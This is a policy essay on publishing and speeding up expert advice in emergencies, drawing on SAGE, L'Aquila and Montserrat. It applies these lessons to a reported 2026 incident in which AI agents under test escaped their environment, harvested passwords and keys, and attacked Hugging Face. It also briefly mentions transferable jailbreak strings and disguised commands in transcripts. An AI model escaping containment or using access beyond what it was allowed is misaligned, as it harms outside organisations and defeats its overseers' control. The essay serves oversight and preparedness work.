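Before 2020, SAGE published its papers only once an emergency was over. Vallance told the Covid-19 inquiry that this was established practice, and that there were also concerns about security and about ministers' need to consider their options in private. The Cabinet Office decided whether to publish. A first batch of papers came out on 20 March 2020, but routine publication, usually within two weeks of a meeting, began only on 29 May, nine weeks after the prime minister ordered the first lockdown.

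By 30 April 2021 the government had released 684 papers and minutes, about eight for each of SAGE's 87 meetings. It published the minutes of the 18 February 2021 meeting, with 19 papers, four days later, on the same day as its plan for lifting restrictions, so it could evidently publish quickly when that suited ministers.

Most SAGE participants would have welcomed openness from the start. Edmunds told the inquiry that secrecy leads to speculation and then to distrust. Whitty agreed that publication should be the default, but he worried about naming the scientists, many of whom suffered abuse once the public knew who they were. He argued that publishing names may do more harm than good if the best experts refuse to serve because they fear for their families. One answer is to publish the advice at once and the names a little later, after everyone has had security advice. The EU panel cannot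 do this, because its members' names and CVs are already online.

Scotland's advisory group published short summaries of its meetings from the start, but full minutes only from November 2020. It published hardly any of its papers. Northern Ireland's group published no minutes. Governments across the UK published much less of their economic advice than of their scientific advice, which Hallett thought could have given the mistaken impression that science alone determined policy. After an AI incident, the same imbalance could make a decision to leave a model on sale look like a scientific finding when the deciding factor was a Treasury forecast.

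Few people will read 684 documents, so published advice still needs explaining. Government scientists gave journalists regular background briefings on the data and SAGE's papers, and the main public research funder ran a website on the evidence. The briefings were sensible because a reporter who understands a model's limits can correct a minister's mistakes about them.

### "Following the science"

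From March 2020, UK ministers held televised press conferences, often with Vallance, Whitty or another scientist beside them. At 15 of the 30 held between 17 March and 17 April, a speaker claimed in some form to be "following the science", though the public could not yet read most of that science.

The phrase misled people by implying that scientists had made the decision, when ministers had also weighed the economy, the law and what people would tolerate. Alex Thomas, an expert witness at the inquiry, thought ministers used the phrase as a "shield" when decisions were unpopular. It also gave the false impression that there was one settled scientific view, which made every change of policy look like an admission of error. Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase after talking to Whitty on 28 February, but the government went on using it for weeks.

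Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability and might have contributed to the abuse that scientists received. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed, because in his experience scientists gave advice and politicians made the decisions. That was true inside government, but people watching the press conferences at home saw a minister and two scientists, and nobody from the Treasury. Angela McLean, who became chief scientific adviser in 2023, thought this arrangement added to the misunderstanding.

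In autumn 2020 modellers drew up draft worst-case scenarios, which describe how bad things could realistically get without countermeasures. The government used them in public to justify the second lockdown, and when events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a failed forecast. A minister explaining a pause in AI testing might be similarly tempted to present an adviser's worst case as a prediction. Advisers should see any such presentation before it is made public, and the minister's office should have to publish the scenario's assumptions with it.

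Hallett suggested "informed by the science" as a better phrase, though she thought it still left out the other considerations. Ministers could drop the slogan and state their reasons. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, a minister might have said that the advisers could not tell whether the public safeguards would have prevented the attack, that many businesses relied on the model, and that she had decided to leave it on sale for two weeks while UK AISI checked. The public could then distinguish the scientific advice from the minister's decision and hold her responsible for it.

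Hallett also recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice and the minutes of expert groups at the earliest opportunity in a "whole-system" emergency. She allowed exceptions for reasons such as national security, personal safety and commercial confidentiality. The UK Government replied in March 2026 that its science office would try to publish SAGE's material as soon as practicable. It added that full disclosure might not always be appropriate, and that the government of the day would have to weigh the risks against factors such as the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

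Public opinion is a strange item on that list, because a government could cite it to withhold almost anything embarrassing, whereas Hallett's exceptions protect particular people or secrets. The reply's warning that publishing advice on something new can cause harm is more convincing, and it applies directly to AI. The government made no specific promise on economic advice. Even if the government had accepted the recommendation in full, it would have applied only to emergencies on the scale of a pandemic or a national power cut, and the attack on Hugging Face was far smaller.

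### L'Aquila, 2009

In early 2009, the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, had been shaking for months. The area had more than 100 tremors in March alone, according to *Reflections on the L’Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, was predicting earthquakes from radon emissions, a method scientists do not accept, and people were frightened.

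Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent members of the national major risks commission to a meeting in L'Aquila. In a phone call that investigators recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. He said a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence because they released energy. This is wrong because an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so small tremors do almost nothing to prevent a large one.

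The experts met on 31 March for about an hour. Enzo Boschi, the head of the national institute of geophysics, said that a major earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. That was a fair summary, since later calculations suggested that the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake many times over but left it below 1 per cent on any given day.

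The public heard a different message. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the civil protection department's deputy head, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were discharging energy. He also agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. After the meeting, he and one of the scientists, Franco Barberi, spoke briefly to the press with local politicians. The commission issued no statement of its own, and its members signed the minutes only after the earthquake.

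The earthquake struck L'Aquila at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Some families there had a custom of sleeping outdoors after strong tremors. Two such tremors came on the evening and night before, but relatives of the dead later testified that the official reassurance had persuaded people to stay indoors.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. In October 2012 a local court sentenced all seven to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for. In 943 pages of reasons, the judge, Marco Billi, blamed the scientists for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation, Physics World reported. Scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing them for failing to predict an earthquake, and the chair of the major risks commission resigned.

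In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two years (Mackinnon, 2014). Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes on 20 November 2015 (Cartlidge, 2015). A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in 2016.

Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, counts the L'Aquila trial among the most misunderstood events in disaster research. The scientists were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, argue that the case was about officials who play down risks to keep the public calm, which has few consequences for them as long as nothing happens. The judges disagreed over whether experts who let an official speak for them share responsibility for what he says. Billi, the trial judge, thought they did,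 while the higher courts held that the experts had not committed a crime.

The final rulings protect advisers from prison, but the advisers' silence was still unwise. The scientists had a few days to correct De Bernardinis, and one sentence from Boschi on the evening news might have changed what some families did. It might also have changed nothing, since a chance of a major earthquake below 1 per cent would not have kept most people out of their houses for a week, and the unsafe houses were the bigger problem. But the residents would have decided with accurate information.

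Scientific American's *The L'Aquila Verdict* noted that nobody at the meeting was responsible for telling the public what the experts had concluded. SAGE has someone to do this, but if the chief scientific adviser misdescribed its view on television, a participant who corrected him would come close to breaking the rule against speaking for the group. The guidance could let participants correct public misstatements of advice they helped to write, provided they tell the chair first. The EU panel's chair can already correct a commissioner's account if he reveals nothing confidential. Both bodies should also insist that no official describes their conclusions before they have reached any.

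Punishing advisers also does harm, because those who fear prosecution for reassuring people will warn them too often. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict in the L'Aquila earthquake case, thousands of people in the Garfagnana district of Tuscany spent a night outdoors after the authorities warned of an earthquake that did not come. If an AI panel called for a pause after every escape from a test environment, people would soon stop listening to it.

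### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often assume that admitting uncertainty reduces public trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, participants read that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Some saw only that figure, some also saw a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and others read that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Another experiment used an article on the BBC News website.

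Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range had little effect on their trust in the figure or its source. Vague wording lowered trust more, though only by a fraction of a point on the rating scales. An AI panel should prefer "between 2 and 20 per cent within a month" to "some risk remains" if it has grounds for the numbers.

Disagreement among experts seems to do more damage than technical uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the published experiments in 2020 and found that expert conflict tended to have negative effects on audiences, while error ranges and similar technical doubts usually had neutral or positive ones. This is a drawback of reporting how many members of a panel agree. Doing so is probably still worthwhile, because if a newspaper later uncovered a split, the panel would appear to have hidden it, although the experiments did not test that. Panels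 can reduce the damage by explaining what the disagreement is about.

Advice that overstates certainty can reduce public trust when the facts change. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments on forecasts of Covid-19 deaths with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty increased support for using the forecasts at first, but a later reversal could erase that gain or reduce trust in science. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues found something similar in an online trial with 328 people in Britain. Participants read either a confident or a cautious announcement about a vaccine, then learned that it worked less well than hoped. Trust in the government fell only among those who had read the confident version.

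In experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, published in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that frank information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. Candour may therefore make people less likely to follow a minister's advice now, but more likely to follow it in the next emergency.

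These were survey experiments, and most measured reactions to one or two messages within minutes. None concerned an AI incident, where the public knows less and many people already distrust the companies. Still, the results on reversals fit the Hugging Face case closely. Outside investigators later disputed OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, and a panel that had repeated it as fact would have had to retract it. The panel could have avoided this by writing that the explanation was the company's and that nobody else had checked it.

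### What publication could damage

The most serious objection to publishing advice on an AI incident is that it may teach someone to cause another. Software security researchers routinely handle this risk by telling the vendor about a flaw first and publishing after a fixed period, whether or not the vendor has repaired it. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

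The routine suits the software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited in July, because a vendor could repair it, but it suits weaknesses in AI models less well. A company may need months to train a bad tendency out of a model, and a method that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text designed to get past the safeguards of openly available models also worked on several commercial ones. For these weaknesses, the panel should publish what happened and who should take precautions, but hold back the method until the main developers have had time to respond. Keeping the event itself secret would be worse, because other companies running the same kind of test in July needed to know that agents could escape from it.

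Share prices are a weaker reason for secrecy. Advice that Google should withdraw a model could cost its parent company's shareholders billions, but they would lose the money whenever the advice came out. The greater danger is that someone who sees the advice early will trade on it. A draft alert goes to 60 panel members, the secretariat and the AI Office, and someone might be tempted even though such trading would be illegal. In the United States, the FDA publishes briefing papers before its drug advisers meet, and stock exchanges often suspend trading in a company's shares while a committee debates its product. An AI panel could similarly release market-sensitive advice to everyone at once, after the exchanges have closed.

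The third risk is to an enforcement case. The Commission must hear a provider before fining it, and the provider's lawyers would use any published sentence that sounded like a verdict. The AI Act therefore requires those who apply it to protect the confidentiality of investigations and legal proceedings, but the panel's own list of exceptions omits this ground. Accident investigators handle the same problem by limiting what they publish. The US National Transportation Safety Board usually issues a preliminary report about a month after an air crash, with the facts so far and no finding on the cause. A panel can state that agents reached the internet on a certain date and that it does not know whether the safeguards would have stopped them. It should not say whether the company broke the law, which is not a scientific question.

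### Immediate release, delay, or a confidential annex

| Option | What the public would have had if a panel had advised on 22 July 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full and immediate release | All the advice on the same day | Advisers who had seen confidential evidence could not write it down |
| Full release after two weeks | Nothing until 5 August, during which two companies disclosed further intrusions | Officials and the company explain the incident alone at first |
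| Public summary with a confidential annex | The main findings on the same day | Readers cannot check the summary against the annex |

Publishing advice immediately works well when the advisers have only public information, as they would have had on 22 July. It ends speculation about what they said and makes it hard for a minister to misquote them. Once they have read a company's logs, immediate publication gives them a reason to leave out the most useful details, so ministers may not get all the advice they need.

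A fixed delay before publication gives ministers time to decide and vendors time to repair flaws. The American central bank has used long delays for decades. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to compare what members said before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared, but they also became more likely to go along with others. Hansen, McMahon and Prat thought the benefits outweighed the harm. An AI panel could keep the better preparation and avoid some of the conformity by publishing its arguments and the balance of opinion without recording who said what.

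Two weeks is too long to wait for the main findings, because the public makes up its mind in the first two days. In L'Aquila, the earthquake came six days after the meeting. Two weeks is a reasonable limit for minutes and background papers, which take time to clean up.

A public summary with a confidential annex fits AI incidents best, though it has a poor precedent. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on secret intelligence assessments, which outsiders could not compare with the published text. Lord Butler's official review found in 2004 that the dossier had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was, so readers thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

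When advisers publish a summary and withhold an annex, they should write the summary themselves, give the same confidence levels as the annex, and sign a declaration that nothing they have withheld would change the summary's conclusions. The summary should list the subjects in the annex and the reason for withholding each. Each item in the annex needs its own release date. Details of a software flaw could be published once the vendor has fixed it, or after 90 days at the latest, and evidence for a penalty could be published when the case closes. Anyone who wants to extend a date should have to publish a reason.

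Someone other than the minister should be able to challenge a refusal. In Britain, a journalist can request the annex under the Freedom of Information Act and, if refused, complain to the Information Commissioner. The EU's law on access to documents gives people in its member states a similar right, with the European Ombudsman or the courts as a last resort. Both routes take months, which is too slow for an emergency but quick enough to deter an official who wants to keep the annex secret permanently.

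## Giving advice within hours or days

An advisory body can start early and still give its most important advice late. SAGE first met on Covid-19 nine days before Britain confirmed a case, but two months later its scientists were still finding out how fast the epidemic was growing. The EU Scientific Panel was already in place when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but it held its special meeting on loss of control 88 days after the attack ended.

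### SAGE from January to March 2020

Hallett records that Vallance called the first meeting, on 22 January 2020, as a precautionary SAGE. He therefore did not have to wait for COBR, which first met about the virus two days later. According to its published minutes, SAGE had met 18 times by 23 March, when Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown.

| Date in 2020 | SAGE's assessment or advice |
|---|---|
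| 5 March | People with symptoms, and their households, should isolate at home, starting within one to two weeks |
| 10 March | Britain probably has 5,000 to 10,000 cases, and the peak is 10 to 14 weeks away without countermeasures |
| 13 March | Data reach the modellers five to seven days late, so there are more cases than SAGE had expected |
| 16 March | Cases may be doubling every five to six days; ministers should add social distancing measures as soon as possible |
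| 18 March | Ministers should close schools as soon as practicable |
| 23 March | Intensive care numbers are doubling every three to four days, and London's hospitals could run out of capacity within ten days |

The early estimates relied heavily on data from Wuhan, but Britain's outbreak started differently. Vallance told the inquiry that infections had arrived across the country in February and March, largely from Europe rather than directly from China. Testing had concentrated on travellers from listed places and their contacts, so the official count missed many cases. Intensive care figures were a better guide, but patients reach intensive care a week or more after they catch the virus. Lorenzo Pellis and colleagues, some of whom modelled the epidemic for the government, later estimated that cases across Europe had doubled about every three days before restrictions.

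An AI panel could make a similar mistake, because its first estimate would probably come from a different model or a different kind of test. It should record where each early number came from and what evidence would change it, and somebody should check for that evidence every day.

### What a week costs

If cases double at a steady rate, a delay multiplies them by a simple formula, with both times in days:

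growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay | Doubling every six days | Doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 days | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 14 days | 5 times | 25 times |
| 28 days | 25 times | 645 times |

A minister who believed that cases were doubling every six days would have expected them to roughly double during a week's delay. If they were doubling every three days, they would have grown fivefold. Late data made this worse, because at that rate modellers using week-old figures would have seen only a fifth of the current cases.

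The Covid-19 inquiry concluded from modelling that a lockdown on 16 March, a week earlier, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48 per cent. This implies that the delay roughly doubled the deaths. The formula's factor of five assumes that growth continues at the same rate, but growth had slowed, partly because many people had already cut their contacts after Johnson asked them to on 16 March.

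The damage in the attack on Hugging Face grew in steps, as agents from OpenAI's own tests found new passwords and keys, and nothing published about it suggests steady doubling. Software that copies itself, however, can spread by doubling. In January 2003 the Slammer worm at first doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds, and it reached more than nine-tenths of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. If an AI model ever spread like that, no committee could advise in time. Network operators would need permission to disconnect systems without asking, and advisers would need to help write the instructions for this beforehand.

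Advisers should ask in the first hour whether the incident is still spreading and, if so, how. The answer determines whether the advice is needed that day or that week.

### The EU's clocks

An EU panel member who wanted documents from a company before proposing an alert would need two decisions from the AI Office. The European Commission's rules give the Office two weeks for each, counted from a complete submission, so the two decisions could take four weeks, about nine times as long as the July attack.

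The other steps add to this. If members take two days to authorise the request, the company takes two weeks to answer, the rapporteur takes three days to read and draft, and the panel takes three days to vote, the whole process lasts 50 days. But two weeks is the Office's maximum for each decision. If the Office took two days each time, the company answered in three days and the panel finished each of its own steps in a day, the process would take ten days.

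| Cause of delay | Legal or practical | Who could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 members must back a request, and 31 an alert | Legal | The panel, by voting online within a day |
| Up to two weeks for each AI Office decision | Legal maximum | The AI Office |
| The company's time to answer | Mostly practical, since the Commission sets the deadline | The Commission, by asking a few urgent questions first |
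| Finding a rapporteur and checking for conflicts of interest | Practical | A duty group |
| Agreeing a first text among 60 people | Practical | A duty group |

In July 2026 the Commission also faced an unavoidable legal delay, because it could not investigate providers until 2 August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as calling Europe's response to the attack "silence". The Commission could have made a public statement, but it could not yet order anyone to answer questions. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers escapes from tests, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises, could cause another delay. The Commission should publish its legal reasoning before the next incident, so that the panel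 does not spend its first days on that question.

A duty group of three would fit the existing rules, which already provide for a rapporteur and two contributors and allow only them to read a company's documents. With 60 members and weekly shifts, each member would be on duty two or three times a year. Keeping a second trio in reserve, in case someone on duty has a tie to the company concerned, would double that. The AI Office would have to make the shifts an official task to pay for them. The trio could not send an alert, because the law requires a majority vote. But it could have a draft ready on the first evening, and the panel's rules of procedure should let it send the AI Office a short preliminary note in its own name.

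The European Commission gave the special meeting a wider agenda than the July attack, so the 88 days before it do not show how fast the panel can react to a single event. Still, the panel held no special meeting on loss of control before October. The UN's panel, which has no emergency role, published its brief on the attack 70 days after it ended. It released the text as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for the meeting of world leaders in New York.

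### The first 72 hours

If the British government had asked a scientific panel for advice on 21 July 2026, the day of OpenAI's announcement, the panel could have produced a first statement, a situation report, an options paper and a list of corrections by 24 July.

The secretariat would spend the first four hours phoning experts to ask about ties to OpenAI and whether they could work on the incident for three days. It might need to call a dozen people to get eight. Under the UK government's guidance, SAGE should choose the most appropriate experts over the most accessible ones. That is right for the first week but difficult in the first few hours because, as the guidance acknowledges, eminent people are hard to assemble quickly. The panel should start online with whoever on its register is free and suitable, and add others the next day.

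In the next four hours, the chair and an official who knows which decisions are coming should agree on no more than three questions, because a longer list would delay all the answers. On 21 July the questions might have been whether GPT-5.6 Sol should stay on sale while somebody checked its safeguards, which British organisations needed a warning, and whether British laboratories should stop similar tests.

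The first statement should be ready about twelve hours after the request and fit on one page. It should separate what the panel has confirmed from what the company claims, list the most important unknowns, and give the time of the next update. On 21 July the panel could have confirmed the intrusion but not OpenAI's account of it, and should have said it did not know whether the public version's safeguards would have held. Ministers sometimes find such a page disappointing, but they can repeat it in public without withdrawing it later.

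Three subgroups would then work overnight and through the second day. One would reconstruct what the agents did, another would work with UK AISI on the safeguards, and the third would work with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify exposed organisations. Under the British guidance, at least one participant in each subgroup attends the main meetings and passes information between the two. This matters more when the groups have only a day, because one may be relying on a claim that another has already disproved.

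After 24 hours, the panel would send its first situation report to COBR's situation cell, which compiles a single account for everyone involved in the response. The British template marks new information, usually in red, and the chair signs off the report. At least one version should be suitable for wider circulation among scientists, so it would have to leave out any confidential information from OpenAI.

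The options paper would follow at 48 hours. For each option, it should give the likely effect on the risk, the side effects, how quickly the government could reverse it, and whether ministers have the power to impose it. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a law firm's summary of proposals from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, lists proposed emergency powers to direct AI companies' actions and restrict access to their models. Britain has not passed a law granting these powers, so in July ministers could only have asked OpenAI to carry out most of the options.

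At 72 hours the panel should review its statements, mark each as confirmed, changed or withdrawn, and set a date for the next review. The list of exposed organisations, for example, would have needed changes within a week, after the disclosures of 28 and 30 July.

### What the panel needs in advance

A panel can advise within hours or days only if someone has prepared for it. The register of experts should list each person's private phone number, deputy, declared interests and available hours. This is especially important because the chief scientific adviser may know little about AI. Vallance told the inquiry that the post can go to a scientist from any field, and that it was chance that he had a background in medicine and pharmacology.

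Vetting for security clearances has to start even earlier. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, who used to work on advanced AI risks at UK AISI, names vetting as an obstacle to using outside experts' knowledge. He also helped develop training on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. Such training should save time in an emergency, because officials who understand what a test environment is will ask better questions.

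The British guidance favours advice that scientists write and review before an emergency, then adapt to the event. For AI, four drafts would cover many of the possible incidents: an escape from a test environment, the theft of a model, a fault in a widely used model, and a model that helps people to carry out an attack. Each should list the first questions for the company, the records it must keep, and possible measures with their side effects. Scientists cannot write the section on safeguards before a model exists, but the questions change little between models.

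The duty group should also meet automatically when a company reports that a model has escaped from a test. Some of these meetings would prove unnecessary, but one that ends after an hour is a small burden.

### Exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France practised for AI emergencies. It was published ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. RAND Europe, a research institute, ran the exercises with UK AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had backed. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so pressure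 on the first company no longer solved the problem.

Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and depended on the developer's account of its risks. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than general warnings or silence. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The first two problems came up again in July, when European governments had only the companies' accounts of what had happened.

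The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has run two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign partners. The first was in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aim as finding out what information agencies and companies should share, and how. CISA published a handbook based on the exercises in January 2025. Co-operation under the handbook is voluntary, so it would help most when the company involved is willing.

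RAND, an American research organisation, has also run many games that are not government exercises. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players acted as the president's senior security advisers in an AI crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games about losing control of AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* has the clearest finding on speed. In its seven two-hour games, the players, who included former federal officials, struggled to identify who was behind an attack and choose a response in time to make a difference.

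None of these exercises seems to have tested a scientific panel. In a useful test, the organisers would ring the members without warning on a Friday evening and time how long it took to get eight of them online. They would give the panel two sets of logs that disagree, withhold the company's own records, and change an important fact after the panel's first statement. Governments would also have to act on what they learned. The Covid-19 inquiry found that by June 2020 the British government had completed work on only eight of 22 lessons from Cygnus, a 2016 flu exercise.

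### Advising without consensus

Experts given three days to advise will often still disagree at the end. In 1976 volcanologists argued publicly about La Soufrière, a volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe, while some 70,000 people stayed away from their homes for months. The large eruption that some of the volcanologists feared never came.

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano began to erupt on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean. William Aspinall, a British risk specialist, persuaded the scientists there to use structured expert judgement, a way of combining experts' estimates that Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft in the Netherlands, had developed. The scientists' estimates informed the alert levels, which determined which parts of the island people had to leave.

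The organiser begins with test questions, usually about ten, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer nine times in ten. The organiser then gives each expert an accuracy score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a very wide one. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a set limit.

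If one expert's ranges miss one answer in ten, and the other nine fall almost evenly on either side of her middle estimates, her accuracy score is about 0.68. If a second expert's ranges miss seven of the ten answers, with four below his ranges and three above, his score is about 0.0001, and his opinion on the real question gets almost no weight, however eminent he is.

Weighting experts by their test results can offend people, but evidence supports it. Mark Burgman and colleagues found in 2011 that experts' status and experience poorly predicted the accuracy of their estimates. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reported that weighting experts by their test results beat simple averaging in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke was judging his own method, though other researchers can repeat the calculation from the data.

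On Montserrat, scientists who had already answered the test questions could give new estimates quickly whenever the volcano changed. Even with good estimates, 19 people died on 25 June 1997 when fast-moving clouds of hot ash and rock hit an area that the authorities had closed but where some people had continued to farm.

An AI panel would have trouble finding good test questions because there have been few incidents. Unpublished test results could supply some. For example, before METR and Redwood published their findings in August, an organiser with access could have asked what share of transcripts contained a disguised command (the answer was just over 7 per cent). Predicting such figures is a different skill from predicting whether an incident will recur, so the panel should treat the experts' weights as a check on its judgement and also publish the unweighted estimates.

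### Five experts and a threshold

Suppose five panel members estimate the chance that agents being tested will break into another organisation within a month if companies keep running similar tests. Their estimates are 5, 10, 10, 40 and 60 per cent. The minister has already decided to ask for a halt if the chance is above 20 per cent.

The mean of the five estimates is 25 per cent, so she should ask for a halt, but if she uses the median (the middle estimate), the figure is 10 per cent and she should not. The geometric mean of the odds, a third common method, gives about 19 per cent. The same estimates can therefore lead to opposite advice, depending on how she combines them.

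A 20 per cent threshold makes sense if the minister thinks a break-in would do five times as much harm as a halt. If she has no grounds for trusting one expert more than another, she should treat their estimates as equally likely to be right, which is a reason to use the mean. The median guards against a single outlier, but two of the five experts are well above the threshold, and the median would be the same if both had answered 99 per cent.

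Weighting members by their performance on test questions could raise or lower the combined estimate. If the two members who answered 10 per cent did best, they might each get 35 per cent of the weight, with 10 per cent for the member who answered 5, 15 per cent for the member who answered 40 and 5 per cent for the member who answered 60. The combined estimate would then be 16.5 per cent. If the member who answered 40 did best and got half the weight, with 20 per cent for the member who answered 60 and 10 per cent for each of the others, it would be 34.5 per cent.

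The panel should choose its method before anyone sees the numbers, or members will be tempted to choose the one that gives the answer they want. It should also send the minister all five estimates with the reasons for them. Members' estimates often differ because they read the question differently. In July 2026 some members might have thought only about OpenAI, which had stopped its tests, while others included companies that were still running theirs. The chair can find this out in an afternoon by collecting private estimates, sharing them without names, letting members discuss them, and then collecting private estimates again. If the estimates still differ, the minister will know what the experts disagree about.

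### Tiredness, groupthink and a second group

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe how a close group of advisers can stop questioning its own assumptions. Collecting estimates privately before the discussion helps, because nobody can simply copy the chair. It does not help when everyone starts from the same mistaken assumption, as the modellers did when they relied on data from Wuhan.

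Tired people are also less likely to notice a mistake. Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer found in 2000 that people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on some tests as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. A panel that works through the night therefore needs shifts. Three subgroups of three people need 18 experts to cover two shifts, or 20 with a chair and deputy. Hallett notes that governments had mostly used SAGE for short emergencies before Covid-19, when it had to work for two years. The British guidance now warns against overburdening particular experts in a long emergency.

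A second group of perhaps four people could work solely on challenging the main panel. In its 2024 report on preparedness, the Covid-19 inquiry recommended that governments bring in such "red teams" from outside the civil service to test their plans. For an AI incident, the group should see the same evidence as the panel and read the panel's draft only after writing down its own explanation. It would then have twelve hours to produce one page with the best alternative explanation, the assumption that would do the most damage if wrong, and the evidence that could decide between the two explanations.

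In July 2026, a challenge group's obvious target would have been OpenAI's first account of the motive. By asking whether the agents would still have attacked if they already had the answers to the test, the group would have anticipated what outside investigators found in August. It could not have answered the question without the transcripts, but the question would have belonged in the first request to the company.

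The members should be people who actually doubt the main view, if there are any. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments published in 2001 that a sincere dissenter led groups to think more widely than someone playing devil's advocate did. Objections from someone playing a role are easy to dismiss, and members may feel they have considered the alternatives when they have only heard them.

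The chief objection to a challenge group is that there are too few experts. In Britain, four more people might be a fifth of everyone who is qualified, available and free of ties to the company. The panel could borrow experts from abroad, since much of the early work uses published information, or recruit specialists in accident investigation or statistics who know less about AI but are good at finding weak arguments. Another objection is that a minister who wants to delay can quote the dissenters. To limit that, the challenge group should not be able to hold up the main advice. Its page would go to the minister at the same time, and a minister who waited because of it would have to say what evidence she was waiting for and by when she expected it.
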